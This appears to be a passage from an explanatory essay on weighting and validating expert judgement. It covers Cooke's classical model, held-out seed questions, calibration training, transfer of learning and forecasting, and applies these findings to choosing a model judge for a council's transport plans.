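For the first engineer, the calibration total is 20 × (0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45)) = 0.89, and a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly 83% of the time. The third engineer has three times the first one's information score but a calibration score more than 400 times lower, so the third gets almost no weight. Experts below a certain calibration score get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel its best score on the seed questions.

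Across 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that about three-quarters of 530 experts would fail a standard test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level on questions from their own fields.

Good calibration is slightly different from what the council wants in a judge, though. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) describes two imaginary forecasters who predict rain on 1,000 days, each using every probability from 5% to 95% equally often. For the first, it rains on 5% of the days given 5%, on 15% of the days given 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50% and always rains on the rest. Cooke regards the second forecaster as wildly inaccurate, and his method would penalise those figures. But a council that only wanted to know whether it would rain should hire the second forecaster, whose figures are always on the right side of 50%. Choosing between two drafts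 is more like predicting whether it will rain, so the record of Cooke's method is only indirect evidence of how well people choose, because the method measures how well they state their uncertainty.

### Testing the weights on hidden questions

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights given to experts still help on questions that weren't used to set them. Researchers can seldom check this on the questions of interest, because the answers rarely become known. Instead, they hold out some of the seed questions, set the weights using the rest, and compare the weighted panel with an equally weighted one on the held-out questions.

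Clemen held out one question at a time in 14 studies, and the weighted panel outperformed the unweighted one in nine. If the weights made no difference, it would do so in nine or more studies about 21% of the time.

Cooke thinks this test is biased against weighting, and he uses a coin to explain why in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013). One expert gives heads an 80% chance, and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weight and the panel's forecast is 50%. If a researcher hides one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the panel's forecast for heads rises to 68%. The researcher then scores the panel on the hidden tail, to which it gave 32%. Hiding a head has the same effect in reverse, so the panel always does worse than it would have with the 50% forecast from the full record.

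Later tests hid several questions at once. In his reply to Clemen, Cooke split the seed questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables*, tried every possible split. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, applied the same approach to newer studies and based their main result on splits that hid a fifth of the questions.

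| Test | Questions hidden | Weighted panel beat the equal one |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons, from 13 studies |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | A fifth | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | A fifth | 42 of 49 studies |

The rows overlap, since the 49 studies include the 33 before them. Some of the 62 were also parts of one larger study that used the same experts. After removing those, and any studies already among the 33, Colson and Cooke count 31 wins out of 40. Other researchers ran two tests that hid one question at a time. Weighting won clearly in the test covering 28 studies, but the test covering 40 found no significant difference.

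Cooke invented the method and is an author of three of the five tests in the table, but the pattern is too regular to dismiss. It is less clear what the weights improve. Panels are scored on calibration multiplied by information, and the weighted panels won on information. They gave narrower ranges that were slightly less well calibrated, with an average calibration score on the hidden questions of 0.43 in the 49 studies, against 0.54 for the equal panels. In the 33 studies, the weighted panel's combined score was 3.4 times the equal panel's on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on the hidden ones.

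Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts are real or only luck. For each panel, they created 1,000 random panels by shuffling the answers to each question among the experts. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should rank in the top 5% of the shuffled panels' scores in only two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are better than their colleagues at stating how uncertain they are, at least across questions in one field.

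That is the best evidence here that scores on one set of questions predict scores on another. But the hidden questions also had answers and came from the same collection as the questions used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the results might not extend to the questions of interest if something peculiar to the seed questions caused the differences between experts.

Other critics doubt that anyone can measure expertise reliably enough to base weights on it. Cooke's reply to Bolger and Rowe, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), argued that they had ignored the public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe responded in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could settle whether unequal weights are worth having. The two sides partly disagree about what would count as a test, and hidden seed questions can't resolve that disagreement.

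### When the seed questions come from another field

A developer who picks a judge of transport plans by its mathematics scores is using seed questions from a different field. Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022) studied the same practice with people in *What is a Good Calibration Question?* Weighted panels again beat equally weighted ones on the combined score but not on calibration. It made no appreciable difference whether the weights came from relevant or irrelevant questions.

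This could mean that skill at stating uncertainty is general, so any questions will reveal it. But the experts could not adapt their knowledge to very different fields, and scores on the questions that set the weights did not accurately predict performance on irrelevant questions. Neither kind of question improved calibration, so the similarity may only mean that both were equally unhelpful. Hemming and colleagues advise analysts who can't find relevant questions to weight everyone equally and improve the judgements in other ways. For the developer, that would mean not choosing between judges by how well they do on algebra.

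Too few seed questions also make the ranking unreliable. In Cooke's simulations, an overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time outscored a perfectly calibrated one in 24% of tests with five questions and 14% of tests with ten. Model developers don't have this problem, because they can ask a judge ten thousand questions.

### Training people to know what they don't know

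Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for Calibration*, tried to teach calibration, the skill that Cooke measures. People made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment, with three sessions, gave the same pattern.

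People who improve that quickly have probably learned to be more cautious with probabilities in general, rather than to recognise which answers are likely to be wrong. Like the single-number corrections fitted to model judges, this habit helps where people are overconfident by about the same amount, but could make their probabilities less accurate elsewhere.

People's confidence varies with the material. *Components of probability judgment accuracy* compared people's answers to general-knowledge questions with their predictions of basketball results. On general knowledge, people chose the right answer more often and their probabilities were more accurate overall, but they were also more overconfident and more poorly calibrated. A person who learned to adjust their confidence on one of these tasks would therefore start with the wrong adjustment on the other. Still, people were fairly consistent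 across the two tasks in some respects, so part of the skill seems to depend on the person rather than the task.

In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) tested experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts tended to know better than non-experts which of their answers were right, but they still made systematic errors. The study compared the groups within each field, so it doesn't show whether a climate scientist would also know the limits of her knowledge about investment.

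*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports a more encouraging result from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Less than an hour of training in probability and reasoning made forecasts of world events 6% to 11% more accurate over the following year. The training was general and forecasters applied it to new subjects, but it was written with that kind of forecasting in mind.

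### How far people carry what they learn

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether people apply what they learn to tasks unlike the ones they practised. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, thought the argument had stalled because researchers used "far transfer" to mean very different things. They described nine ways a new task can differ from an old one. Six concern the context, including the field of knowledge, the time that has passed, the purpose of the task, and whether people do it alone or with others. Three concern the skill itself, including whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle, and whether people have to notice for themselves that it applies.

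They concluded that there is substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but that researchers had not tested the conditions most critical to many important questions. They also thought it misguided to look for a single figure for how well far transfer works. A single figure would be just as misguided for a model judge moving from proofs to transport plans, because some conditions change and others don't. The field and what makes an answer good change completely, but the judge still reads text and writes a verdict, perhaps a second after its last proof.

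The hardest part of transferring a skill can be noticing that it applies. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, had people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. They then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Most people didn't see the connection until the experimenters hinted that the story might help, and then most of them did.

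People can therefore have a skill and still fail to transfer it, much as a model's training may fail to draw out what it learned earlier. The developer could try the equivalent of a hint by instructing the judge to check each figure in a plan the way it checks the steps of a proof. But the hint worked because the two problems had the same solution, and whoever gave it had to know that. The judge was also most likely to handle the parts of a plan that resemble a proof even without the instruction.

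### Judgement calls

Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose quick judgements were often excellent, while Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to find where they disagreed and ended up largely agreeing. People can develop trustworthy intuition if their environment is regular enough for some cues to predict what happens next, and if they have long practice with good feedback to learn those cues. Feeling confident is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

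Competition mathematics meets both conditions about as well as anything can. Parts of the council's plan meet them too. For example, an engineer who has priced two hundred bridges and seen the final bills could be worth trusting on the next one. The choice between the two whole drafts doesn't meet them, because few people see many ten-year plans through to the end.

Kahneman and Klein also noticed that people can have real skill in some parts of a job and little in others, without knowing where the boundary is. For example, an auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Similarly, a judge's success on the checkable parts of a plan may not justify trusting it on the rest, where it has had no practice.

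Training can give a model the practice that people lack, because a model can get more feedback in a week than an engineer gets in a career. But practice does not make the outcomes themselves more regular. If traffic in ten years depends on an economic crisis that nobody can foresee, no judge will learn to predict that traffic, and the best available judge will report that it is unpredictable.

### Forecasts for years ahead

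Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) scored about 82,000 political and economic forecasts by 284 experts. The experts did little or no better than guessing, and worse than simple statistical extrapolation. Tetlock then led the team that won a forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015. The team identified the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, and they kept their lead in later years. Their skill on one set of verifiable questions thus predicted their skill on another.

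But most of the tournament's questions were settled within a year, so its results can't show whether the same people would be good at ten-year forecasts. A forecaster can succeed over three months by knowing that things usually stay as they are and updating quickly on news. Neither habit is much help to a council that has to commit its money now.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The questions were about things that change slowly, which gave the experts a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on the topics where specialists had no advantage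 even at short range.

This gives some support to using short-range results as a guide, though it compares topics, not individual forecasters. If specialists can't beat generalists on next year's traffic, the council has little reason to prefer them on traffic in ten years. If they can, the advantage may last. The developer could apply the same check to its judge, using parts of transport plans that are settled within a year, such as whether a contractor finishes the first bridge on time. Those questions are much closer to the target questions than mathematics is, but there won't be many.

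### Moral verdicts

Moral philosophers have as good a claim as anyone to trained judgement on questions of value. There is no answer key for their verdicts, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman could test whether the verdicts changed with the order in which dilemmas appeared. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave pairs of moral dilemmas in varying order to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. In one familiar pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one version, the person can divert it onto a track where it will kill one, and in the other, they can push someone into its path.

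The order of presentation changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also changed which general principles the philosophers later said they accepted, such as the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. Philosophers have practised more on these principles than on any other part of the subject.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) repeated the test in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* and added a case about a disease outbreak, with the same outcome worded as either lives saved or deaths. The wording swayed philosophers as much as other academics. The effect was no smaller when the researchers made philosophers wait and think about other ways to describe the case, or when they reported expertise on that question or having already had a stable opinion about it.

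The order in which someone hears two stories doesn't affect which moral verdict is correct, so these verdicts depended partly on something irrelevant. But the studies used short, artificial cases and quick answers, and a philosopher who spends a year on a paper may do better.

Developers can train a model judge to be more consistent, as they did with J1. On the tram question, they could reward it for giving the same verdict in both orders, without knowing which route is right. That would remove one known fault from the judge's moral verdicts but would not make them more likely to be correct.

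### From people to model judges

A good score on seed questions is stronger evidence about a person than about a model. An engineer who can estimate the cost of past tram lines probably learned to do so through the same degree, site visits and meetings that taught her to read a plan. She also has everyday experience in common with other people, such as paying bills and waiting for buses, so a council consulting her can assume a good deal of common sense. A model may get the same score because it has read the answers, which Cooke's experts have not, or because it has learned which kind of answer tends to be right.

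Model judges are much easier to experiment on than people. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers made 2,200 judgements in the longer experiment, while J1 trained on ten times as many pairs of responses. A developer can also train a model in thirty fields and compare it with an identical copy that skipped the training, which is impossible with a person. Such experiments could fill in many of the conditions that Barnett and Ceci found untested. The negative results on people may therefore reflect how little training they had more than the limits of training, although the broad training tried on models so far hasn't produced much transfer to open-ended tasks either.

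Cooke's method also depends on experts who differ from one another. Weighting helped most when the panel contained one excellent expert who could be given all the weight. A panel made of copies of one model has no better member to favor, and a panel of different models is less varied than it looks. A developer could shuffle the verdicts of several model judges, as Cooke and colleagues shuffled their experts' answers, to learn whether any judge is reliably better than the others on questions with known answers. For the transport plans, the council would probably gain more from adding a few engineers to the panel, because their mistakes would at least differ from the models'.
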